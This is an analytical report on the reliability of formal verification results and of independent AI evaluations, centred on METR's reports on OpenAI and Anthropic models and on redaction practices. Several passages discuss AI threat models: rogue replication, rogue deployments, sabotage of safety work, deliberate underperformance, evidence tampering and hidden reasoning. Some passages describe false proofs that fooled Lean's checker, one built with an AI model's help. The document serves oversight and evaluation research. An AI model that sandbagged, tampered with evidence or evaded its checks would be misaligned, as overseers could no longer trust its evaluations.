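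Six years later Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several servers. The researchers read the code, tested it with simulated network and disk faults, and checked whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others. They found 16:

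| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | The server expected each request to arrive in one piece and crashed when one didn't |
| Specification | 2 | An assertion repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, the build tool reported the program as verified |

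In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified systems' protocols. A sample of 555 bug reports from four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were larger and had far more users.

They explain the result by redundancy. A verified component can break a verified property only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or the verifier contains a matching one. Unverified properties don't have this protection. For example, the proof did not cover memory use, and one of the 16 bugs crashed a server when code generated from a verified source ran out of memory for nested function calls.

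In IronFleet, the researchers changed seven lines to disable the handling of duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known the specification left this out and that their definition of correctness did not require it. They added a comment to the code to make the omission clear, which is in effect a residual claim. Whether or not the omission was a bug, the word "verified" would have misled a user who expected each request to run exactly once.

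The company could test whether the theorem requires the approval check by deleting the check from the gate and running the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the theorem does not require the check.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes a more recent experiment with lean-zip, a file compression program. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip and proved that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. The blog's author removed the theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, and set the agent to attack it. After more than 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a memory error in the runtime system that every program written in Lean relies on, and a way to crash lean-zip through its archive reader,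 which has no proofs.

A correct theorem can still leave out a lot. Two functions that returned every file unchanged would satisfy this one, although they would compress nothing. The theorem covers only data loss, so the other requirements need their own theorems.

### Lists of assumptions that a tool can print

The seL4 developers wrote their list by hand. Some proof tools can generate part of such a list, which makes it harder to forget an entry.

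lean-zip's authors used Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Somebody who hasn't finished a proof in Lean can write `sorry` in place of the missing steps. The editor shows a blue double tick beside a theorem when the checker has accepted its proof, but the reference manual for Lean warns that the tick also appears when the theorem relies on *another* theorem with a `sorry` in it. The command `#print axioms` exposes such gaps by listing everything the theorem takes for granted, directly or through other theorems:

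| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `propext`, `Classical.choice`, `Quot.sound` | Standard axioms of Lean's logic |
| `sorryAx` | This theorem, or one it relies on, is unfinished |
| A name containing `_native` | Lean ran compiled code and trusted the answer, so the compiler must be right too |
| Anything else | Somebody declared an extra assumption |

Anyone with the files can rerun the command, so the axiom list is itself machine-checked. But the list doesn't include conditions in the theorem's statement, because they aren't axioms. If the gate's theorem begins "if the database returns only stored records", that condition won't appear, so a report needs the full statement as well as the list.

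GNATprove, which verifies programs in the SPARK language, sorts its results by how it obtained them. AdaCore's *How to View GNATprove Output* describes a summary table with these columns, here with invented numbers:

| Total | Flow | Interval | Provers | Justified | Unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 10 | 150 | 6 | 4 |

Three kinds of automatic analysis settled 190 of the 200 checks. A programmer accepted six more with a written reason, so those are attested until someone independent reviews them. The other four remain open. The output can also include the tool's version and the exact command, which a reader needs to repeat the run. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* matches each of the tool's assumptions to the step in the company's development process that covers it, such as peer review of code outside the SPARK language.

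Assumptions can also contradict each other. Suppose a programmer states that a function will only receive a number above 10 and below 5. No such number exists, so a verifier can "prove" anything about the result. Dafny (2023), another verification language, introduced a warning for proofs that succeed without using the claim they are supposed to prove, which is a sign of contradictory assumptions. A second warning identifies assumptions that no proof needed. The Dafny manual also lists an audit command for finding unproved assumptions.

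A hand-maintained status table can stop matching what the tools did. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports that the documentation for libcrux, a cryptographic library, marked one module "yes" for correctness. By default, however, the build accepted that module's proofs without checking them. One unchecked claim was that numbers between 0 and 4,095 fit in a single bit. Symbolic Software also found two errors in the specification. In one, a wrong constant made a zero unpack to 832 under one setting, when the published standard requires 0.

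Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with CE Labs, which had written that nobody had found bugs in its verified code. By Symbolic Software's own account, the running code handled all three cases correctly. An attempt to prove that this code matched the wrong specification should therefore have failed and exposed the error, so Symbolic Software seems mistaken in arguing that completed proofs would only have shown that the two matched. The case supports running the proofs and publishing the log.

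*Pre-QED* offers a good example of a claim worded with its limits. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes proofs that a program always finishes normally, without memory errors or failed assertions, on any input below 64 MB. The proofs cover only the library calls that a particular test program makes, and they rely on a formal model of the processor and operating system. The company's assessor could word the gate result in the same way:

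A proof checker accepted a proof that the gate releases a change only if the approval database holds a record approving it. The proof has no unfinished steps and uses only standard axioms. It assumes that the database returns only stored records, and it does not cover who can write those records.

### When the checker accepts a false proof

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits used a contradiction in Lean to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, as described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Lean had two definitions of how to extract a piece of a text, one for reasoning and one for running. For a position far beyond the end of the text, the first gave an empty piece and the second gave the whole text. Together they implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Lean displayed its blue ticks,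 but the axiom report contained a fourth entry with `_native` in its name, so a reader who checked the report would have known that the proof relied on the compiler.

A bug from July 2026 was worse, because it was in the kernel, the small program that checks every proof. An axiom report lists only what a proof assumes, so it cannot reveal a missing check in the kernel. Ramana Kumar, with help from an AI model, had published a false disproof, with no `sorry` in it, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the bug let a malicious program prove any theorem, even under the strictest checking procedure that Lean recommended. Six days earlier, another release of Lean had fixed a different kernel bug, which was found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and did not affect the strict procedure.

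That procedure is meant for proofs that may be deceptive, and Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. A tool called comparator then confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes the kernel's check. It can also check the proof with several independently written kernels.

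One of those kernels, nanoda, did not have the July bug, but the disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda because that version had an unrelated bug in a related place. skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. The developers conclude that a second kernel still helps if users keep both up to date, since the attack needed a bug in each program. But the failures were not statistically independent, because whoever builds a false proof can search for inputs that defeat both checkers. A report should name the kernels and their versions so readers can tell whether a later bug affects the result.

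As checkers improve, the reliability of a verdict depends more on the specification. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers for the output of untrusted solvers and also wrote the specifications. Human and independent reviewers found defects in those specifications, including some inherited from published standards. Another lesson from the project is that a verified checker doesn't help if the surrounding code prints the wrong verdict. The IronFleet build tool had the same kind of failure when it reported success after a crash.

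### Verification that stops partway

Many programs are too complicated to verify completely. A model checker searches a program's possible states for one that violates a property. If it runs out of time or memory, it traditionally reports "unknown", and everything it has established is lost. In 2012, Dirk Beyer, Thomas Henzinger, Erkan Keremoglu and Philipp Wendler proposed conditional model checking, in which the tool instead outputs a condition under which the program is correct.

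Take a program that makes users wait after *n* failed logins. The waiting time must always be positive:

```
if n < 50:
    wait = n + 1
else:
    wait = n*n*n - 49*n*n + 1
assert wait > 0
```

Suppose a tool can handle addition but not multiplication of variables. It can verify the first branch, since *n* is never negative, but not the second. A conventional report would be "unknown". A conditional report would be "correct if *n* < 50", and a second tool could take this as its input and check only the case *n* ≥ 50. In that case, the waiting time equals *n*²(*n* − 49) + 1, which is positive, so the combined condition is "true".

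Both tools could still be wrong about the real program if they treat *n* as a whole number with no size limit. Many programs store numbers as signed 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. At *n* = 1,307 the formula gives 2,148,977,243, and a machine that wraps round on overflow would store a negative waiting time. The printed condition omits the assumption about size because it is part of the tools' model of arithmetic. A conditional result therefore also needs a list of assumptions like seL4's.

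A conditional verdict is more useful to an assessor than "unknown" because the company can make the condition a rule. If the company can verify the gate only for changes that touch fewer than 50 files, it can have the gate refuse larger ones.

### Unknown results and witnesses in SV-COMP

SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers, gives tools a reason to admit when they don't know. Each tool receives a program and a property and has to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" within limits on time and memory. From 2016 the scoring rules were:

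| Answer | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True (the program has the property) | +2 | −32 |
| False (the program violates it) | +1 | −16 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |

If a tool's "true" answers are right with probability *p*, each scores 2*p* − 32(1 − *p*) on average. This is positive only when *p* is above 16/17, or about 94 per cent, and the threshold for "false" answers is the same. A tool whose answers are less likely to be right scores better on average by answering "unknown". XCCDF's flat score, by contrast, can reward a weak checker.

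SV-COMP also asks tools for a witness, which is evidence that a separate program, the validator, can check. A violation witness describes how to reach the error. In the login example, it could be the input *n* = 1,307, and a validator could run the program with that input. A correctness witness usually contains invariants, which are facts that remain true each time a loop repeats. Suppose a loop starts with *i* = 0 and *s* = 0, and each repetition adds 1 to *i* and 2 to *s*. The invariant *s* = 2*i* shows that *s* is always even. A validator only has to confirm that the invariant holds at the start and that one repetition preserves it. The repetition preserves it because if *s* = 2*i*, then *s* + 2 = 2(*i* + 1).

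Finding an invariant can be very hard, but checking one is usually much easier. The tool that found it, which may be an AI system, doesn't have to be trustworthy as long as the validator is. If an unfamiliar verifier returns only "true", the result is closer to an attested one, because the reader has to trust the verifier.

### An audit that abstains

Abstention also works for claims about statistical models. Software reliability growth models describe how failures accumulate during testing. Engineers may want to know whether the curve has an inflection, such as a point where failure discovery stops accelerating and begins to slow. *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models* (Huynh, 2026) separates three claims: that the model is mathematically valid, that the fitted curve has a certain shape over a stated period, and that the underlying failure process also has that shape.

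A curve fitted to 14 days of data from an IBM project has no inflection within that period. When the same curve is extended to 21 days without any new data, it has one at about day 14.55. Both statements about the curve are correct, but neither establishes that the real failure rate was about to slow.

To certify the second claim, one program searches for a certificate and another checks it. For one family of models, the curve bends upwards or downwards according to the sign of

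*q*(*t*) = 1 − *p r*²*t*²

where *p* and *r* are fitted constants. If *p* = 1 and *r* = 0.2, *q* is about 0.04 at *t* = 4.9 and about −0.04 at *t* = 5.1. It falls steadily between those times, so it crosses zero exactly once there. If the checker can also prove that *q* is never zero elsewhere in the period, there is exactly one inflection. A grid of sampled points would not be enough, since *q* could touch or cross zero between them. If the checker can't prove a sign or can't cover the whole period, it abstains.

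Huynh tested this on 180 synthetic requests, of which 174 were within the audit's rules. The checker certified 169 and abstained on five, and a separate program agreed with every certified result. An abstention does not mean that a model is invalid, so a report of this test should give both figures instead of a 97 per cent "pass rate". Huynh also used Lean to prove that a correct certificate guarantees the number of inflections. That proof does not cover the Python program that checks the certificates or the code that reads the input.

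A second part of the audit compares records with trusted information. It rejected all 840 records that contained mathematical disagreements, while four simpler checks together caught 646. But it missed 424 records in which Huynh had altered a field.

None of this settles the third claim, about the underlying failure process. Huynh tested one statistical procedure for it on 1,000 simulated histories. In one group of 200, the procedure gave a single number of inflections for only 22 histories, and 11 of those results were wrong.

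## What can an outside evaluator conclude from evidence it cannot verify or publish?

Anyone with the files can rerun the proof about the approval gate. For the clean-training criterion, the company has only the developer's letter, so it might ask an outside evaluator to investigate. But the evaluator may have to rely on statements from the developer that it cannot verify, and the company may have to rely on the evaluator without seeing the evidence.

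An evaluator that can verify more of the evidence may be able to publish less of it. In November 2025, METR published most of the grounds for its report on an OpenAI model, but it took several of OpenAI's statements on trust. In 2026, it spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and saw far more for itself, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Five assumptions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

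The 2025 report by METR concerns GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. It considers two developments that could lead to AI systems taking control from people. In one, AI speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold. In the other, called rogue replication, AI systems acquire and keep the resources to run independently of humans. METR concluded that neither was likely from this model or from OpenAI's next six months of development, provided that progress stayed on trend. The argument has three steps:

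1. METR measured the model's time horizon as 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.
2. It projected past growth forwards and took a pessimistic case, which gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that most other ways of projecting the trend would stay below 20 hours.
3. It argued that even 20 hours would not be enough for either development, partly because agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks.

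The report pairs five assumptions behind this argument with assurances from OpenAI:

| METR's assumption | OpenAI's assurance, in summary |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to mislead the evaluation | Nobody artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and there was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model is not much better than earlier ones at underperforming on purpose or tampering with evidence | Its capabilities fit the trend in training compute, and there is no particular reason to think its reasoning is harder to monitor than METR would assume |
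| METR's results fit what OpenAI's researchers know | No known evidence directly contradicts them, and OpenAI has shared any technique known to improve performance drastically |
| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence gathering, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI does not rely on it for critical safety work, and it cannot do security-critical work without some human oversight |
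| The assumptions behind the 20-hour limit are reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information related to them |

METR states below the table that it has "not independently verified these statements" and assumes they are true.

An assurance can be true without supporting the assumption next to it. If training had indirectly rewarded the model for hiding its reasoning, the assurance about "direct" pressure would be true but the assumption would be false. Likewise, "no known evidence" could mean that nobody had looked. The last assurance would be true whether the information OpenAI shared supported METR's assumptions or cast doubt on them. The assurance about monitoring names GPT-5, an older model, possibly by mistake.

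The exact wording therefore matters, but readers have only a summary, which METR considers accurate. Lucas Sato of METR said in an online comment that the redactions in its earlier report on GPT-5 included details and specific language from the "assurance checklist", but that none had affected the conclusions or the tone.

### If one assurance were false

| False assurance | What would fall | What would stand |
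|---|---|---|
| No incentive to mislead | The time horizon as an estimate of full ability, the projection and both risk conclusions | The tasks that the model completed |
| No jump in tampering or underperforming | METR's check for deliberate underperformance, which involved reading the model's reasoning | The scores, but only as a minimum |
| All powerful techniques shared | The time horizon, which would be too low, and everything calculated from it | The result with METR's own agent software |
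| No easy way to sabotage | Any evidence from OpenAI that the model could have altered | METR's own test runs |
| Reasonable assumptions about the trend | The six-month projection | The measurement of this model |

Each of the five assurances helps rule something out, such as a hidden ability or a sudden jump in progress. If any one were false, METR could no longer put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and both risk conclusions depend on that limit.

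The third row allows a rough calculation. The projection multiplies the current time horizon by expected growth, so a technique that raised the horizon by half would also raise the pessimistic case by half, from 13.4 hours to about 20. Counting reward hacks as successes comes close to that. When METR did so, the horizon rose to 3 hours 50 minutes, which would take the pessimistic case to about 19 hours. METR wrote that this difference would not change its conclusions. A pessimistic case above 20 hours would not show that a model is dangerous, but METR would need a new argument for the third step.

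METR checked some of this itself. It tried other agent software, removed seven faulty tasks and looked for signs of deliberate underperformance in the model's reasoning. It found no such signs, though it called its evidence weak. It also compared its results with other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. If OpenAI were careless or insincere, several assurances and the benchmark scores could be wrong together, so five assurances from one company are weaker evidence than five from separate sources.

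Later results are consistent with the projection. Both figures given above for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, about 6 and 13 hours, are within the pessimistic case. This mildly supports METR's method, and nobody needed to see OpenAI's confidential information to check it.

Some later evaluations relied on the developer even more. METR (2026) based its preliminary assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, together with background on earlier models. METR had access for ten working days and ran only a few tests of its own. A reader who knew only that an independent evaluator had assessed the model could easily assume that most of the evidence came from the evaluator's own tests.

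### Redaction statements

When a company can remove material from an evaluator's report, readers need to know whether the missing parts mattered. METR's recent agreements let it disclose whether the company used its right to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. It puts this in a statement at the top of the report. Three examples from 2026 differ a good deal:

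| Report | Redaction statement, in summary |
|---|---|
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* | Except where the report notes it, no company redacted anything else important to the conclusions |
| METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) | The report describes every redaction that was important to the conclusions |
| METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) | Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative |

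The last two came out on the same day and drew on the same visit to Anthropic, so the statement describes a particular set of conclusions and not the evaluator's access in general. Like a qualified audit opinion, it is meant to let readers know that evidence is missing before they reach the findings.

A statement that nothing important was redacted relies on the evaluator's own judgment of what is important, and it covers only material the evaluator saw. If a developer never mentioned an experiment, the evaluator could still truthfully make that statement.

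### How companies could leave the Frontier Risk Report

For the Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public details METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one highly robust.

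The companies had no right to approve the public report, though they saw a draft a week before publication. METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements but writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It discloses several reasons:

- Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information.
- METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed some details that supported key claims without any note in the text.
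- METR rarely contested redactions, partly to keep good relationships with the companies.
- It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

The companies' right to leave silently affects how to read the whole report. If five companies had joined and the one with the weakest safeguards had left, the report would have covered the other four with no mention of a fifth. There is no sign that this happened, but readers can't rule it out. Requiring the evaluator to name every company that starts would solve the problem, although fewer companies might then agree to start. METR stands by its conclusions despite these limits, and few evaluators have described their own compromises in this much detail.

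### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's largest investigation of a single developer, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examined how far AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

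METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny gives these figures, as multiples of the earlier rate:

| Figure | Value | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 | One preferred analysis |
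| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | Statistical uncertainty within that analysis |
| Range across analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores |
| Estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 | A wider set of models |
| Judged range | 1.3 to 3 | METR's overall view of what would not surprise it |

The confidence interval excludes 1.4, although a reasonable variation of the same analysis produced that figure. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

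The judged range is the hardest to interpret because METR formed it after seeing evidence that readers cannot, so it needs a clear label. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) labels it "CI", the usual abbreviation for a confidence interval, although no formula produced it.

METR also guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If progress has doubled, that would mean AI added 0.8 times the earlier rate and other factors added 0.2 times. METR says this estimate is substantially uncertain, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

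### What METR could and could not discuss

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it said its redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss publicly. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better results from the same amount of computing), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR writes that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic asked it to remove.

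The table helps readers judge each conclusion separately. They can examine the analysis of benchmark scores and disagree with it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have much less evidence for judging the finding that neither bottlenecks nor strong diminishing returns would stop progress from accelerating further. A reader who trusts only the published analysis of the index could use the range from 1.1 to 2.9 and treat the finding about bottlenecks as METR's opinion.

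Even readers who trust METR's honesty can't be sure its conclusion is correct. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another honest expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same documents.

METR disclosed some problems with the process as well. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work, and METR's policy is to disclose conflicts it cannot remove. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

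### Parliament asks for the full report

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the complete report. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne gave the company a week to send it or justify each redaction.

Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White gave this as the reason for all the redactions, without addressing them individually, and accepted "that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

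Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. Anthropic's stated reason is much weaker against this second request, because giving the report to a committee that kept it secret would not help a competitor. The company could still argue that every extra copy makes a leak more likely. If the committee got the report, the public would have to rely on the committee as well as on METR, but the committee, unlike METR, does not depend on Anthropic for access to future models.

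### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit can support:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company more as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
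| AAL-3 | Take fewer of the company's claims for granted and examine more of its systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out deception by the company on any matter significant enough to affect the conclusions | Not yet feasible |

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max resembles AAL-1, since it concerns one model and accepts the developer's assurances. The Anthropic investigation has some features of AAL-2, such as access to internal data and a company-wide question. Both fall well short of AAL-4, so such reports should mention that they assume the developer did not deceive the evaluator.

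These levels mostly measure the gap between the evaluator and the developer, so even an AAL-4 audit could reach the public as a single sentence. Brundage and colleagues address publication separately and would allow a summarised or redacted public version, provided that the board, the executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report. They also want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse when an important one no longer holds. Under that rule, the conclusion of METR's 2025 report would have lapsed as soon as OpenAI began to use the model for critical safety work.

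### New terms of access

Evaluators' terms changed a good deal between late 2025 and late 2026, but not steadily in one direction:

| Work | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Companies could withhold non-public information or leave silently, but could not veto the report |
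| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR signed off the final text |
| Acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with METR, on 15 October. Six METR staff received this access, along with company hardware and a place to work, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*).

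Under these terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Three weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence about acceleration. A redaction that removes only a few words can still remove the most important evidence, so readers cannot tell from a promise of narrow redactions how much of the argument will be published.

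OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in mid-November with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The scope matters as much as the redactions, because a report with no redactions can still omit questions that were outside the scope. A report should therefore list the questions that the assessor wanted to examine but could not.

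### Whether a reader can rely on the verdict

The strongest reason to accept a verdict with withheld grounds is that there may otherwise be no verdict. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions in the Anthropic report but accepts them if it could not have appeared otherwise. He suggests that the US Congress subpoena the redacted material. Outsiders with access to unpublished material can also find where a company's public wording is too confident. In its private risk report in August, Anthropic was less confident than in the public version that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

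People also rely on financial auditors without seeing their working papers. Brundage and colleagues cite other industries in which independent auditors review confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders trust. But financial auditors follow shared standards, and other bodies inspect their work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar system for AI, including an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Until such a body exists, the comparison shows how AI evaluators could earn this kind of trust, but not that they have earned it.

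Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues the other side in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, despite working at METR. Cotra accepts that outside scientists must generally trust an evaluator not to lie, but argues that they should be able to read the report and judge difficult scientific questions for themselves. Published evidence also lets companies learn from each other, brings in scientists with different incentives, and shows which evaluators are competent. The last benefit is the most important for a verdict, because readers can't distinguish a rigorous investigation from a friendly one if the evaluator publishes only conclusions. Cotra accepts that companies' confidential information and limits on evaluators' time rule out complete transparency. But the November report, published six weeks after Cotra's essay, fell well short of the transparency Cotra calls for on its most important evidence.

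Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Anthropic can also end METR's access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which involved a partnership with the developer. Readers who cannot see the evidence therefore have to consider the evaluator's incentives, although none of this shows that a particular finding is wrong.

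A small calculation shows how much those incentives matter. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and an independent evaluator with secret evidence reports that it is true. The reader also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the company has enough influence to get whichever answer it wants. The probability that the claim is true is then:

| If the company has no influence, the evaluator is right | The company wanted "true" | The company wanted "false" |
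|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 77% | 90% |
| Always | 83% | 100% |

In the top left cell, for example, the evaluator reports "true" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92 if the claim is true and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28 if it is false. The value in the cell is therefore 0.92/(0.92 + 0.28), or 77 per cent. Better access can make the evaluator more accurate, but it cannot raise the values in the left-hand column above 83 per cent. Publishing the evidence can raise them further, because readers could then check for the company's influence.

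A verdict based on secret evidence is most convincing when the company would have preferred a different one. OpenAI presumably welcomed the conclusion that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk. Anthropic's preference is less clear, since a finding of rapid progress could both alarm regulators and impress investors, so its agreement with METR's conclusions adds little to their credibility.

The consequences of a mistake also matter. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, a government that acts on the report may introduce safeguards earlier than necessary. If an evaluator wrongly clears a model on secret evidence, people may remove safeguards they need. A reader can therefore reasonably take precautions based on a withheld argument but refuse to relax them on the same basis.

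An evaluator can also build a track record that readers can check without seeing the evidence behind its judgments. METR's projection for April 2026 was specific enough to be proved wrong, and it apparently held. The November report gives readers less to check because, as Bot Mutiny notes, it publishes no forecasts for future models. Even a few dated predictions, published without the reasoning, would give readers some way to assess METR's judgment later.

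The company with the coding agent could use a similar approach. Suppose the developer lets an outside evaluator search its training records for the company's tests, on condition that nobody publishes what the records contain. The evaluator finds no tests. The clean-training criterion changes from attested to judged, but under the earlier rules it still limits the agent to supervised use, because nobody knows how often the search misses a test. To find out, one member of the evaluator's team could hide altered copies of the tests in a duplicate of the records, and a colleague could search for them. The evaluator could then publish the share that the colleague found, since that figure reveals nothing about the developer's data:

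An independent evaluator searched the training records that the developer provided and found none of the developer's tests. When the evaluator hid 50 altered copies of the tests in a duplicate of the records, the same search found 46 of them. The evaluator cannot publish the records and did not verify that they were complete.

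## How well do AI developers' reports support the conclusions they state?

Developers usually publish a verdict on their own models before any outside evaluator does. It may appear in a system card, which accompanies a new model and describes its tests, or in a risk report, which covers several models over a period. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February considers four ways in which AI could contribute to a catastrophe. It gives a verdict on each, mainly for Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model:

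| Threat | Verdict | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model sabotages the organisation that uses it | "Very low but not negligible" | Alignment tests, monitoring, and the model's limited ability to plan without revealing its reasoning |
| Automated research speeds up technology dangerously | "Very low" | A staff survey and other signs that the model could not do a researcher's job |
| People make known chemical or biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" | Filters, rewards for finding ways round them, and vetting of exempt users |
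| People make new chemical or biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | A judgment that the model cannot yet help well-resourced teams do this |

The summary gives no probability for any of these phrases, and Anthropic writes that it has no consensus on a specific likelihood for the risk from automated research. Readers can tell that "very low" means less risk than "low", but not how much less. The report also calls the risk from automated research "low for the time being" shortly before calling it "very low".

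The wording of a verdict can stay the same while the risk changes. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk of sabotage from the models of summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". Opus 4.6 was more capable, but the verdict on it was almost identical.

### A score just below the threshold

In one trial, Anthropic gave people two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. A control group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models, while the others had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic set the threshold for stronger safeguards at 2.8 times the control group's score:

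| Group | Average score | Multiple of the control score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 25% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

The threshold corresponds to a score of 70 per cent, so both models were below it. But if the ± figures are margins of error, the range for Opus 4 extends to 76 per cent and includes the threshold, while the range for Sonnet 4 ends at 53. (Both ranges ignore uncertainty in the control group's score.)

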